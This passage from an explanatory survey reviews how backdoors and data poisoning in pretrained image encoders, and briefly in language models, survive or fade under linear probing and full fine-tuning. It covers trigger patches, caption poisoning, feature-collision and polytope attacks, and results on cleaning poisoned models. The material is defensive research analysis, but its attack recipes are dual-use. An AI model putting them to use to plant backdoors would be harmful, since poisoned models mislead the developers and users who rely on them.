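Salman and colleagues made that comparison directly. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include 118 kinds of dog, and left every label correct. A network trained on these pictures can learn to associate the square with dogs. They pretrained one ResNet-18 on the poisoned dataset and another on the clean one, then adapted both to other image tasks. The training sets for these tasks ranged from 2,040 photographs of flowers to 75,750 of food, and none of their images contained the square.

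Any wrong answer counted as a successful attack, so the clean encoder serves as the control. Across the suite, the square caused more errors with the poisoned encoder than with the clean one under both linear probing and full fine-tuning, but the difference was smaller under full fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence from images that updating every weight weakens a pretraining backdoor without reliably removing it.

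Two details of the method affect how much weight to put on the size of the gap. Linear probing here kept the encoder's weights fixed but let its batch-normalisation statistics change. The network uses these running averages to rescale signals between layers, so the features could shift slightly towards the target data. Both methods also used identical training settings. A developer would normally tune full fine-tuning separately, and longer training or a higher learning rate might have removed more of the backdoor.

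Salman and colleagues also varied how many dog pictures contained the square. The pretrained network became more sensitive to the square as that number grew. After adaptation, however, a small fraction of poisoned pictures was enough for the backdoor to transfer, and larger fractions did not consistently make it stronger.

They found this surprising and did not explain it. The encoder may learn to detect the square from relatively few examples, and further examples may mainly strengthen the link between the square and the dog labels in the old head. Replacing the head would then discard that extra strength. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot judge the danger of an encoder from how strongly its original classifier reacts to a trigger.

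**Adding the square to the target data.** A developer who knew about the square could try to remove its effect by pasting it onto target images of every class, keeping the correct labels, so that it doesn't predict any class. This fully removed the effect under full fine-tuning but not under linear probing.

The repair was incomplete under linear probing, which suggests that the real encoder mixed the square with features the new tasks needed, like the encoder in the worked example that no new head could correct.

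**Other architectures.** Most of these results come from ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with several other standard architectures, and the backdoor transferred under linear probing in all of them. Under full fine-tuning, it transferred less well in every one of them than in ResNet-18. The main experiments may therefore overstate how well such a backdoor generally survives full fine-tuning. However, this comparison used only CIFAR-10 as the target task, which has 50,000 training images, and a developer with 2,000 photographs may not get the same protection.

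### Poison without labels

Salman and colleagues poisoned supervised pretraining. Many current encoders learn without labels, so an attacker who contributes images has no label to tie the trigger to. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) that the attack can still work if the trigger appears on only one kind of image.

They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and pasted a small coloured square onto half the images in one class. That came to about 650 images, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. After pretraining without labels, they trained a linear classifier on 1% of the dataset, using only clean images. Then they pasted the square onto the roughly 5,000 test images and counted false positives, meaning images of other classes that the classifier assigned to the poisoned class. The table gives averages over ten pairs of class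 and trigger.

| Pretraining method | What the encoder learns to do | Adaptation | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Match two altered copies of an image | Linear probing | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Match a copy to the other copy and its neighbours | Linear probing | 13 | 830 |
| MoCo v2 | Match two copies and separate different images | Linear probing | 23 | 461 |
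| RotNet | Predict how far an image is rotated | Linear probing | 49 | 63 |
| Jigsaw | Put shuffled pieces in order | Linear probing | 47 | 58 |
| Masked autoencoder | Fill in hidden parts of an image | Full fine-tuning | 13 | 82 |

The three methods that match altered copies of an image were by far the most vulnerable. Saha and colleagues suggest that these methods learn to detect the square because it looks almost the same in both copies, which makes it an easy way to give the copies similar features. Since the square appears only on images of one category, such as Rottweilers, the encoder learns to associate it with that category. When they let the square appear in only one of the two copies, false positives for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52, which fits this account.

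Average false positives rose to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF when the linear classifier was trained on ten times as many clean labelled images. Extra data can improve how the classifier uses the features, but under linear probing it cannot change how the encoder responds to the square. If the square produces Rottweiler-like features, a classifier that recognises Rottweilers more reliably may also be more likely to mislabel images containing the square as Rottweilers.

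Of these models, Saha and colleagues fully fine-tuned only the masked autoencoder, because it performed poorly with a linear classifier on so few labels. The attack was much weaker against it. They point out that either full fine-tuning or the different pretraining method could be responsible, and their experiment cannot separate the two.

False positives increased with the poisoning rate in these tests. MoCo v2 produced 1,683 on average at a 1% rate, and hardly more than a clean encoder at 0.05%. Salman and colleagues found no such trend after adaptation, but they counted all errors, whereas Saha and colleagues counted only inputs misclassified as the poisoned class. The two studies also used different kinds of pretraining.

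On the full ImageNet, a poisoning rate of 0.1% raised false positives for Rottweilers from 52 to 1,013. The five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds, including the Doberman and the schipperke. The trigger apparently moved images towards a region of feature space that several breeds share. A model trained for a task with no Rottweiler class could therefore still inherit the attack and misclassify triggered images as whichever class lay nearby.

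### Images paired with captions

An attacker can use captions somewhat like labels. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned images from the web. They put a small patch on some images and paired them with captions describing the class they wanted the model to predict. With 300 such pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the backdoor succeeded about 50% of the time. In a separate attack on one chosen image, three poisoned pairs out of 3 million produced the intended wrong label in 40% of trials, and 15 out of 15 million did so in 20%.

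The number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset held 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it began to weaken once the dataset passed a million pairs. Backdoor strength here means how similar the features of different images become when all of them carry the patch. Measuring success rates directly would have required retraining too many models. Attackers who can place a few hundred images on the web may therefore not need to place more as datasets grow, at least within the range tested.

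The success rates above are for zero-shot classification, which involves no adaptation. The model compares an image's features with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest one. Carlini and Terzis also trained linear probes on 50,000 ImageNet images. The probe was vulnerable to attacks on one chosen image exactly when the zero-shot classifier was, but a backdoor could work on the zero-shot classifier and fail on the probe.

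Carlini and Terzis did not explain this difference, but the condition for a poison to pass through a new head suggests a plausible reason. In zero-shot classification, the features of the descriptions serve as the head, and the poisoned captions tie the patch to features of this kind. A linear probe learns its own weights and may rely on directions along which the patch moves the image's features less. So the new head can make the attack fail even though linear probing leaves the poison in the encoder. They did not test full fine-tuning.

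### Later attacks and a re-test

Later work on image-only pretraining has mostly made the attacks stronger or easier to carry out. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) drops the assumption that the attacker knows each image's class, and again evaluates the result with linear probing.

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger attack. On ImageNet-100, with a poisoning rate of 0.5% and a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, the attack made the classifier choose the attacker's class for 65% to 97% of images with the trigger, depending on the pretraining method. The attack from Saha and colleagues reached 34% to 70% in the same set-up.

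The improvement comes from weakening the image's real content as well as adding the attacker's. Let u be a feature vector of length 1 that represents the attacker's class, and let v be the features of an image with the trigger. Then v splits into a part along u, of size α, and a remainder r at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between v and u is

α / √(α² + ‖r‖²).

Suppose a triggered image's features have a component of length α in the target direction and a perpendicular remainder r. If α is 1 and r has length 2, the cosine similarity to the target is 0.45. Doubling α raises it to 0.71, but shrinking r to length 0.5 raises it to 0.89. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks worked only on α, so the encoder could still represent a triggered panda image mostly as a panda. Their attack also trains the encoder to suppress r, which contains most of what identifies the panda. This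 helps the attack survive a new head, because the features contain less evidence for the correct class that the trigger must outweigh.

Their experiments also show that a success rate can be misleading without a clean control. BLTO, an earlier attack that optimises its trigger with a separate network, succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. But its trigger also succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on unpoisoned encoders, because it already resembled the attacker's class. After they corrected for this, only 9% to 18% remained.

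Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, re-tested six image-only attacks under the same conditions. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with trucks as the target class, so guessing would give a success rate of about 10%. Two attacks stayed at that level. Dai and colleagues think the many clean trucks in the pretraining data kept the encoder from linking the trigger to trucks. CTRL reached 98% with SimCLR but only 10% with MoCo v2. The success rate of the attack from Saha and colleagues ranged from 13% to 39%. Only BLTO and the attack from Chen and colleagues stayed near or above 90% with all four pretraining methods, and the control experiment just described casts doubt on how much of BLTO's success comes from poisoning.

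Dai and colleagues found that the attack from Saha and colleagues almost completely failed on ImageNet-100, although both earlier groups had made it work on that dataset. The attack probably failed because of the trigger's size. Dai and colleagues used the same patch size for small and large images, so the patch covered a tiny share of each large image. The earlier experiments used a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. A success rate for one of these attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the trigger size, the dataset and the pretraining method.

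Dai and colleagues also tested encoders that were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on clean images from two other datasets. They were studying watermarking, in which the owner of a dataset could plant a trigger and later use it to prove that somebody had trained on the data. They measured how much more similar the model's outputs are to one another when all the inputs carry the trigger. With SimCLR, this signal for the attack from Chen and colleagues was 0.80 on the original task, 0.83 after adaptation to one new dataset and 0.42 after adaptation to the other. For CTRL, which hides a faint pattern in the colours of the whole image, it fell from 0.31 to 0.10 and 0.12.

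These numbers show that traces of a trigger can last through adaptation, but they are not attack success rates. A classifier that became equally unsure about every image with the trigger would also give similar outputs for those images. Dai and colleagues do not specify which layers they updated, so the test does not show whether full fine-tuning preserves a working backdoor. For self-supervised image encoders, the evidence for working backdoors comes overwhelmingly from linear probing, with the masked autoencoder as the main exception.

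### Biases that nobody planted

Ordinary datasets contain accidental patterns that can act like triggers. If most photographs of skateboards include a person, a network may use the person to recognise the skateboard. Salman and colleagues tested whether such biases carry over to new tasks as their yellow square trigger did.

One network was pretrained to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which people always appeared with the dogs and never with the cats. A comparison network was pretrained on photographs without people. Both networks were then adapted using 485 photographs of each animal, also without people. The network with the biased pretraining remained highly sensitive to people in the picture under both linear probing and full fine-tuning. This matches the span argument, at least loosely, because training on target data without people should do little to change how the network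 responds to them.

**Gender and age.** They pretrained a network to classify faces as old or young. Men made up 80% of the old faces and 20% of the young ones, so the network learned to associate men with old age. The target data came in three versions, each with 10,000 faces and equal numbers of old and young people: only women, 80% women, and half women and half men. In all three, and under both adaptation methods, the final classifier depended more on gender than one pretrained on balanced data.

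The last version is the most informative, because full fine-tuning did not remove the bias even though gender predicted nothing in the target data. The same kind of balancing had worked for the yellow square. One likely reason is that the square is a single fixed pattern, while the visible signs of gender are spread across the face and overlap with signs of age. Training also lasted only about 200 steps (20 passes through 10,000 faces in batches of 1,024), and more steps might have reduced the bias further.

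In the first two tests, the researchers exaggerated the bias by selecting the images, but in the third they used standard ImageNet. A network trained on standard ImageNet tends to predict "chainlink fence" when they overlay a wire pattern on any image, and "tennis ball" when they add a round yellow shape. They adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and added the same patterns to the test images. With both linear probing and full fine-tuning, the predictions shifted heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch showed no such shift. Networks adapted to other tasks, including bird and scene classification, showed similar shifts.

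No attacker was involved, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 clean training images, so this result is good evidence that full fine-tuning can leave unwanted responses in place. It is weaker evidence about where those responses come from, because the control was a network with no pretraining rather than one pretrained on ImageNet without fences and tennis balls. The experiment therefore cannot separate the influence of those two classes from other effects of ImageNet pretraining.

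### When the target data override the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. In all their experiments, they updated every layer of a ResNet-50 and then examined how much the choice of pretrained network still mattered.

One experiment compared a network pretrained to classify faces as men or women, which should make its features strongly gendered, with three control networks pretrained to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. All four were then fine-tuned to recognise 11 other attributes, with 1,024 images for each. Bias was measured as the gap between women and men in the false-positive rate, such as how often the network wrongly detects bags under someone's eyes. The gendered network ended up no more biased than the controls for seven attributes, but more biased for the other four, which were earrings,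 brown hair, blond hair and eye bags.

The pretrained bias mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few target images. The gendered and control networks became equally biased at around 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. A developer with 2,000 images could therefore avoid the inherited bias for earrings but still have it for eye bags.

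Changing the target data had a large effect. In the eye-bag task, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and the best-performing pretrained network had a false-positive rate 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. When Wang and Russakovsky raised that share to 30%, keeping the total number of images the same, the gap fell to 27 points with no loss of performance. At 40%, it fell to 5 points with a small loss. Reweighting the existing images, which requires no new photographs, reduced the gap less, to 17 points at the 40% setting.

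Wang and Russakovsky found a similar effect when the pretraining data underrepresented some kinds of image. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, and networks pretrained on ImageNet do badly on it because ImageNet's pictures come mostly from richer regions. With 128 target images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, the correct label was among an ImageNet network's top five predictions 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on a more geographically varied dataset. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, by swapping in about 13 photographs, lifted the ImageNet network to 21.7%, so a small change to the target data improved accuracy more than a different pretraining dataset did. Wang and Russakovsky also cite studies of language models in which the target data influenced bias more than the pretraining data did.

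Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also found biases after full fine-tuning, including with the balanced face data. A difference in pretraining may matter more. Wang and Russakovsky's gendered network had learned to recognise gender, but not to predict eye bags or earrings from it. Salman and colleagues' face network had learned to use gender to predict age, which was also the target task. Its features for age may already have included gender, which would make the two harder to separate.

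Salman and colleagues tested whether any effect of biased pretraining remained, while Wang and Russakovsky tested whether the developer could make the final bias small. Both groups can be right, because the target data may greatly reduce an inherited bias without removing it completely.

Even linear probing can sometimes overcome a bias of this kind. Wang and Russakovsky cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who reduced a network's reliance on misleading correlations by retraining only its last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues had about 130,000 face images in the comparable experiments. Their result fits the case in the worked example where the encoder represents the trigger separately.

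All these remedies require knowing what to correct. A developer can count the women in a dataset or look for photographs from poorer regions. But someone adapting a network with a planted backdoor usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, and the target data may contain no examples of it.

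## Experiments with poison in the new task's training data

Now suppose the encoder is clean, but an attacker has added a few doctored pictures to the developer's 2,000 photographs of signs. Linear probing trains only the head on those pictures. Full fine-tuning can also change the encoder, which sometimes helps the attacker and sometimes the developer.

Many of these experiments are clean-label attacks that aim to make the classifier get one chosen photograph wrong.

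### Feature collision

Say the attacker wants the classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a stop sign, the target, for a speed-limit sign. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign, the base, and changes its pixels slightly until the encoder gives it almost the same features as the target. A person still sees a speed-limit sign and labels it as one. This is called a feature collision. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, choose the poisoned image as the x that minimises

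‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the target and b is the base. The first term pulls the features towards the target's. The second keeps the pixels close to the base, and β sets the balance between them. Collisions are possible partly because an encoder discards so much: it may reduce 150,528 pixel values to 768 features, so quite different pictures can end up with nearly the same ones.

Extending the earlier worked example shows what the collision does. Each input now has three numbers: one for its content (+1 for a stop sign, −1 for a speed-limit sign), one for a quirk that only the target has, and one for the attacker's alteration. The encoder turns the quirk into 0.5 on feature 2. It turns the alteration into 2 on feature 1 and 0.5 on feature 2.

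| Photograph | Input | Features | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 |
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Poison: altered speed-limit sign | (−1, 0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | −1 |
| Target: unusual stop sign | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | Not in the training set |

Without the poison, linear probing gives the head w = (1, 0), and the target scores +1. With the poison, the only head that fits all three training photographs is w = (1, −4). Ordinary signs still score +1 and −1, so testing on them doesn't reveal the poisoning, but the target now scores 1 − 2 = −1. Fitting the poison turns the boundary between the two classes so that the poison falls on the speed-limit side, and the target falls there too because it is at the same point in feature space.

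The attack depends on the target having different features from every other stop sign. If its features were also (1, 0), no head could give the poison −1 and ordinary stop signs +1.

### One poison and a frozen encoder

Shafahi and colleagues' first experiment used a frozen Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, with a new head trained to classify images as dogs or fish. The training set had 900 clean images of each class. For each of 1,099 target images from the test set, they made one poison image and trained a new head on the 1,800 clean images plus the poison. The attack worked all 1,099 times, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

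The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. Most of this rotation happened in the first pass through the data, so stopping training early would probably not have helped.

Two features of the set-up favoured the attacker. First, the head had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit the poison whatever its label. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score isn't possible in general. The developer's sign classifier has only 768 weights per sign and 2,000 photographs, so its head might misclassify a single poison, and the attack would then fail. Second, the attacker knew the encoder exactly, which is plausible because anyone can download a popular encoder.

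### When every layer can change

For full fine-tuning, Shafahi and colleagues switched to a small network based on AlexNet, an early image classifier. They had already trained it on CIFAR-10, and continued training all its layers on the same data plus the poison. With an airplane as the target and a frog as the base, a single poison image failed. Its features were nearly the same as the airplane's at first, but by the end of training they were back among the frogs'. The airplane's features stayed with those of the other airplanes, and the decision boundary barely moved.

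The worked example suggests why. The poison and the target share features but not pixels. The poison's alteration appears in the training data, so the gradient for the encoder's response to it is not zero, and full fine-tuning weakens that response. The target does not contain the alteration, so it does not move with the poison. With squared error, infinitely small steps and a starting head of (1, 0), full fine-tuning leaves the target at about +0.6, still classified as a stop sign, whereas linear probing moved it to −1. In this tiny model the head still changes direction, but less than under linear probing.

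To get round this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each base before altering it, and used 50 poisons made from 50 different bases. Because each poison now contained part of the target, training could no longer move the poisons back to their own class just by making the network less sensitive to the alteration. Training also moved the target's features into that class.

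With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. When the targets were airplanes, it succeeded 53% of the time for randomly chosen ones and 70% for the 50 that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. This fits the role of the quirk in the worked example, because an image unlike the rest of its class is easier to separate from that class. When the researchers left out the watermark, the variety of bases or the feature matching, the attack stopped working reliably.

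Under full fine-tuning, the boundary moved by only fractions of a degree even when the attack succeeded, because the target's features moved across it. Linear probing keeps those features fixed, so the attack has to move the boundary past them. An attacker who expects linear probing therefore needs poison that closely matches the target in one known feature space, while an attack on full fine-tuning needs a resemblance between them that training cannot easily undo.

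The success rates are a poor measure of how much protection full fine-tuning gives, because the two experiments used different networks, datasets and numbers of poisons, and the second continued training on the pretraining data instead of moving to a new task. The measurements of how the features and boundaries moved are more informative.

### Surrounding the target

A single collision is fragile if the attacker has only a rough idea of the encoder, because two images with matching features in one network may be far apart in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, propose using several poisons whose features surround the target's. They call this the Convex Polytope attack. The target's features should be a weighted average of the poisons' features,

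φ(t) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + c_kφ(p_k),

where the weights c are zero or more and add up to 1.

Suppose the head gives every poison a higher score for "speed limit" than for "stop". Because the head is linear, the difference between the target's two scores is a weighted average of the poisons' differences. Those are all positive, so the target's difference is positive too, and the head classifies the target as a speed-limit sign. This holds even if the head adds a constant to each score. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse: if the target lies outside the region that the poisons enclose, some linear head can classify all the poisons as labelled and still classify the target correctly.

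This guarantee applies exactly to linear probing, since the features stay fixed and the head is linear. The attacker still has to find poisons that surround the target in the feature space of an unknown encoder. Zhu and colleagues did so by training substitute networks and choosing poisons that worked on all of them.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack with 500 CIFAR-10 images as target data, including five ships altered to get a particular frog classified as a ship. Under linear probing, the attack succeeded around half the time or more on most of the networks tested, while feature collision never exceeded 50%. Under full fine-tuning, poisons that surrounded the frog only in the last layer's features almost never worked. When the poisons surrounded it at several layers, the success rate exceeded 60% on networks whose designs were among the substitutes. GoogLeNet, which has a rather different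 design, remained hard to attack.

They noticed that better networks were more vulnerable under linear probing but may be less vulnerable under full fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a capable network can learn to tell the poisoned ships from the frog if it can retrain its features.

The Convex Polytope method's objective is met once the target is just inside the region the poisons enclose, so a slightly different encoder may put the target outside. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) give each of the k poisons a fixed weight of 1/k, which places the target at the average of their features. They also tested a version that averages each poison's features over three random variations of every substitute network. They report the following results for frogs classified as ships, stating those for full fine-tuning as gains over Convex Polytope.

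| Attack | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Bullseye | 42.5% | 18 percentage points above Convex Polytope |
| Bullseye with averaged features | 47.25% | 27 percentage points above Convex Polytope |

Convex Polytope reached 37.25% under linear probing, so centring the target helped far more under full fine-tuning. This makes sense because full fine-tuning shifts the features, and a target in the middle has to move further to leave the polytope. In a separate full fine-tuning test on car photographs from a different dataset than the pretraining images, Bullseye succeeded 51% of the time and Convex Polytope 34%.

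Aghakhani and colleagues also tested whether the centring itself mattered by trying nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally worked better when the weights were more equal. These results don't show which adaptation method is safer, because the poisons for the two methods were made using different numbers of substitute networks and different amounts of optimisation.

More than half of the attacks failed even under linear probing, where the guarantee should apply. The guarantee requires the head to classify the poisons as labelled, but on average it did so for only about 84% of them. Some targets also had clean frog images nearby in feature space, so the head still classified that region as frog. Doubling the number of poisons from five to ten raised success from 42.5% to 57.75%. Success also depended on the attacker's knowledge, falling to between 20% and 25% under linear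 probing when the substitutes and the developer's encoder had no pretraining images in common.

### A common benchmark

Researchers had tested these attacks in different ways, so Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the original experiments and changed one condition at a time. The table shows two of the attacks. Their feature-collision test did better than the original, probably because they trained for longer and at a higher learning rate.

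| Change to the original test | Feature collision, full fine-tuning | Convex Polytope, linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Each pixel value changes by at most 8 on a scale of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Target flipped left to right after the attack | 7% | 40% |
| Network of a design the attacker did not expect | 4% | 16% |

The second row matters because many of the original poisons did not look clean, and one altered cat was unrecognisable. The result for the flipped target shows how narrow the attacks are, since a stop sign on a real road never looks exactly as it does in one photograph.

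Standard training practice also weakened the attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained the networks with the usual optimiser and with randomly cropped and flipped images, feature collision's success rate fell to 51% and Convex Polytope's to below 20%. They criticised the earlier papers for testing only 30 to 50 targets, often from a single pair of classes, and for drawing the target data from the pretraining dataset. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-100 and adapted to CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded only 16% of the time, although Convex Polytope succeeded 100% of the time.

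Their own benchmark fixes these conditions. Linear probing on CIFAR-10 uses an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 2,500 target images, 25 of which are poisoned by changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 255 scale. Results are averaged over 100 trials with randomly chosen targets, or 25 trials for training from scratch on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Bullseye was the strongest attack under linear probing.

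| What the developer does | Bullseye on CIFAR-10 | Bullseye on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, encoder known to the attacker | 85% | 100% |
| Linear probing, encoder unknown to the attacker | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Training from scratch | 2.3% | 44% |

Poisoning succeeded about ten times as often when the attacker knew the encoder's weights as well as its design. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried the same CIFAR-10 poisons on another ResNet-18 with different weights, the success rate was 10%. Their own tests on unfamiliar weights had given much higher rates, but there the attacker had 18 substitute networks instead of one and could make larger alterations. For a developer who downloads a popular public encoder and freezes it, the 85% success rate against a known encoder is more relevant, since the attacker can download the same file.

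Feature collision was also less effective in the benchmark than its perfect score with a single poison would suggest. The benchmark's ResNet-18 outputs 512 features, far fewer than the 2,500 training images, so the head could not simply fit every image. When the attacker knew the encoder, 25 feature-collision poisons succeeded 22% of the time, and 250 poisons, a tenth of the dataset, succeeded 93% of the time.

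The table has no column for full fine-tuning, and training from scratch is a poor substitute. A network trained from scratch never has the features that the attacker matched, whereas full fine-tuning starts with those features and may keep many of them. The 2.3% is therefore not evidence that full fine-tuning defeats Bullseye.

### Lowering accuracy in general

Attacks on a single image suggest that a frozen encoder is a weakness, at least when the attacker knows the encoder, but experiments on overall accuracy give the opposite result. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a method from Huang and colleagues that makes a tiny change to every training image. The changes are designed to make the labels easy to predict, so the network learns to rely on the changes instead of the images' real content. Test images don't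 contain the changes, so accuracy on those images collapses.

The task was CIFAR-10, and the attacker altered all 50,000 training images. Each cell shows two test accuracies, the first after training on clean images and the second after training on altered ones.

| How the developer trained the classifier | ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 where applicable | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet where applicable |
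|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 94.8% → 19.9% | 94.4% → 18.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.2% → 68.8% | 95.1% → 66.1% |
| Linear probing | 89.7% → 82.2% | 93.0% → 85.2% |

Lu and colleagues' labels are easy to misread. Their "fine-tuning" and "transfer learning" settings both normally use a frozen encoder and differ only in whether the pretraining and target images come from the same dataset. The row they call "input space" is linear probing, and the row they call "original", with accuracy near 20%, is training from scratch.

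Training on the altered data lowered accuracy by 26 to 29 percentage points with full fine-tuning and by about 8 with linear probing. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on clean data, but 13 to 19 points less accurate on the altered data. A likely reason is that linear probing trains only the head, which can use the tiny changes only if the encoder already turns them into distinctive features, and pretraining on clean images does little to teach the encoder to do that. Full fine-tuning also updates the encoder, so it can learn to respond to the changes. Pretraining still helped a great deal compared with starting from random weights, presumably because useful features were available from the first step.

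A frozen encoder does not protect the head from every attack of this kind. Lu and colleagues also added 1,500 poisoned images to the clean training set, equal to 3% of its size, and trained only a head on the ImageNet encoder. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 53.7%, but the poisoned images looked like noise, with pixel values about 290 times as large as normal. When the researchers required the images to look ordinary, accuracy fell only to 88.6%.

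They then tried a method based on feature collision, which works out which features would do the most damage and then alters ordinary images to produce them. Accuracy fell to 71.5%, though much of the drop came from the 12% of poisons that still had abnormal pixel values. Without those, accuracy was 85.8%. When the researchers skipped the images and inserted the harmful features directly into the head's training data, accuracy fell to 50.0%. The head is therefore easy to corrupt, but the attacker is limited by the difficulty of finding normal-looking images that the clean encoder maps to harmful features.

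More modern encoders gave similar results. With a frozen Vision Transformer, unrestricted poisons lowered accuracy by 40 points and ordinary-looking ones by 4 to 6. With CLIP's image encoder, the drops were 41 points and 4 to 7 points. Ordinary-looking poisons did more harm on images of lymph-node tissue, which look nothing like ImageNet images, lowering accuracy by 11 to 15 points from 79.1%. Lu and colleagues did not fully fine-tune these encoders, so only their results for the two ResNets allow a comparison between linear probing and full fine-tuning.

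The opposite results for the two aims are compatible. An attacker who wants to change the answer for one image needs a few poisons close to one point in feature space, and small alterations can often achieve that. Lowering accuracy in general is harder because the poisons have to mislead the classifier about thousands of images that a good encoder already separates well.

### Which triggers a new head can learn

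The same limit should apply to backdoors. In the two-number example, an attacker might put stickers on some speed-limit signs and label them as stop signs. If the clean encoder ignores stickers completely, its trigger column is (0, 0), and a speed-limit sign has the features (−1, 0) with or without a sticker. Any head therefore gives the same output for both, so it cannot learn the backdoor, and the mislabelled signs act only as label noise.

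If the column is (0, 1), the head w = (1, 2) fits all the examples. Clean signs score +1 and −1, and a speed-limit sign with a sticker scores −1 + 2 = +1. A column of (0, 0.1) also works in principle, but the head then needs a weight of 20 on feature 2, which takes longer to learn and is penalized by weight decay. Full fine-tuning has neither problem, since the stickers are in the training data and the encoder can learn to respond to them.

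So a frozen clean encoder should block triggers that barely change its features or that change them differently in every image. It may not block conspicuous patterns. Salman and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on ordinary ImageNet already respond strongly to a wire pattern or a round yellow shape, and a head could easily link such a response to the wrong label.

Schwarzschild and colleagues' results fit this only loosely. One of the attacks they tested, the hidden-trigger backdoor, alters correctly labelled images so that their features match those of images with a small patch, but the patch itself never appears in the training data. In a rebuilt version of the original test, with linear probing on an AlexNet, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, 33% with 5 by 5, and 20% with 3 by 3. Larger patches presumably move the features further. In the benchmark,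 which used 5 by 5 patches, neither this attack nor another clean-label backdoor succeeded more than 10% of the time under linear probing. But both also failed almost completely when the whole network was trained from scratch, so the frozen encoder alone can't explain the low rates. Both attacks also kept the correct labels, and an attacker who can mislabel images has an easier job.

Lu and colleagues' results on unlearnable images are better evidence for the limit. Every training image contained a pattern that predicted its label, but a head trained on a frozen encoder still learned mostly from the images' real content.

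*SCOUT* (2025) reports a similar result for language models in a comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on poisoned text. Full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by an average of 6.3 points across the classification tasks but made the models more susceptible to backdoors. LoRA also changes the features, so the comparison shows an effect of training fewer weights but does not test a frozen encoder.

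The developer's clean photographs also affect what a model learns from the poisoned ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples that fails to create a backdoor on its own can create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. They showed this in language models and an image classifier. Their explanation is that, with poisoned examples alone, either the trigger or something else about the input could account for the label.

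The sticker example behaves the same way. With the trigger column (0, 1), a head trained from zero only on stickered speed-limit signs labelled "stop" settles at w = (−0.5, 0.5). This gives a stickered speed-limit sign a score of +1 and a clean one +0.5, so the model calls both of them stop signs. Adding correctly labelled clean signs moves the head to (1, 2), and the model then calls a speed-limit sign a stop sign only if it has a sticker. A developer who mixes clean photographs into a suspect batch may therefore make the backdoor work better, and testing the suspect batch by itself could miss the backdoor.

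## Experiments in cleaning a poisoned model by retraining

Someone who suspects that a trained classifier contains a backdoor can try to weaken the backdoor by training the model further on clean images from the same task. Researchers have tested this remedy in detail, often with the methods developers use to adapt a model to a new task, but cleaning differs from adaptation because the task stays the same.

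When a poisoned model is cleaned by retraining, the attacker's chosen class still exists, and training usually starts from the old head. The model already classifies clean images well, so its loss on them is low and the gradients are small. This is similar to the worked example, where full fine-tuning changed nothing once linear probing had fitted the clean signs. Training on a new task discards the old head and usually starts with a large loss, so it is likely to change the encoder more. A backdoor that survives cleaning may therefore still fail on a new task.

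### Less poison, harder cleaning

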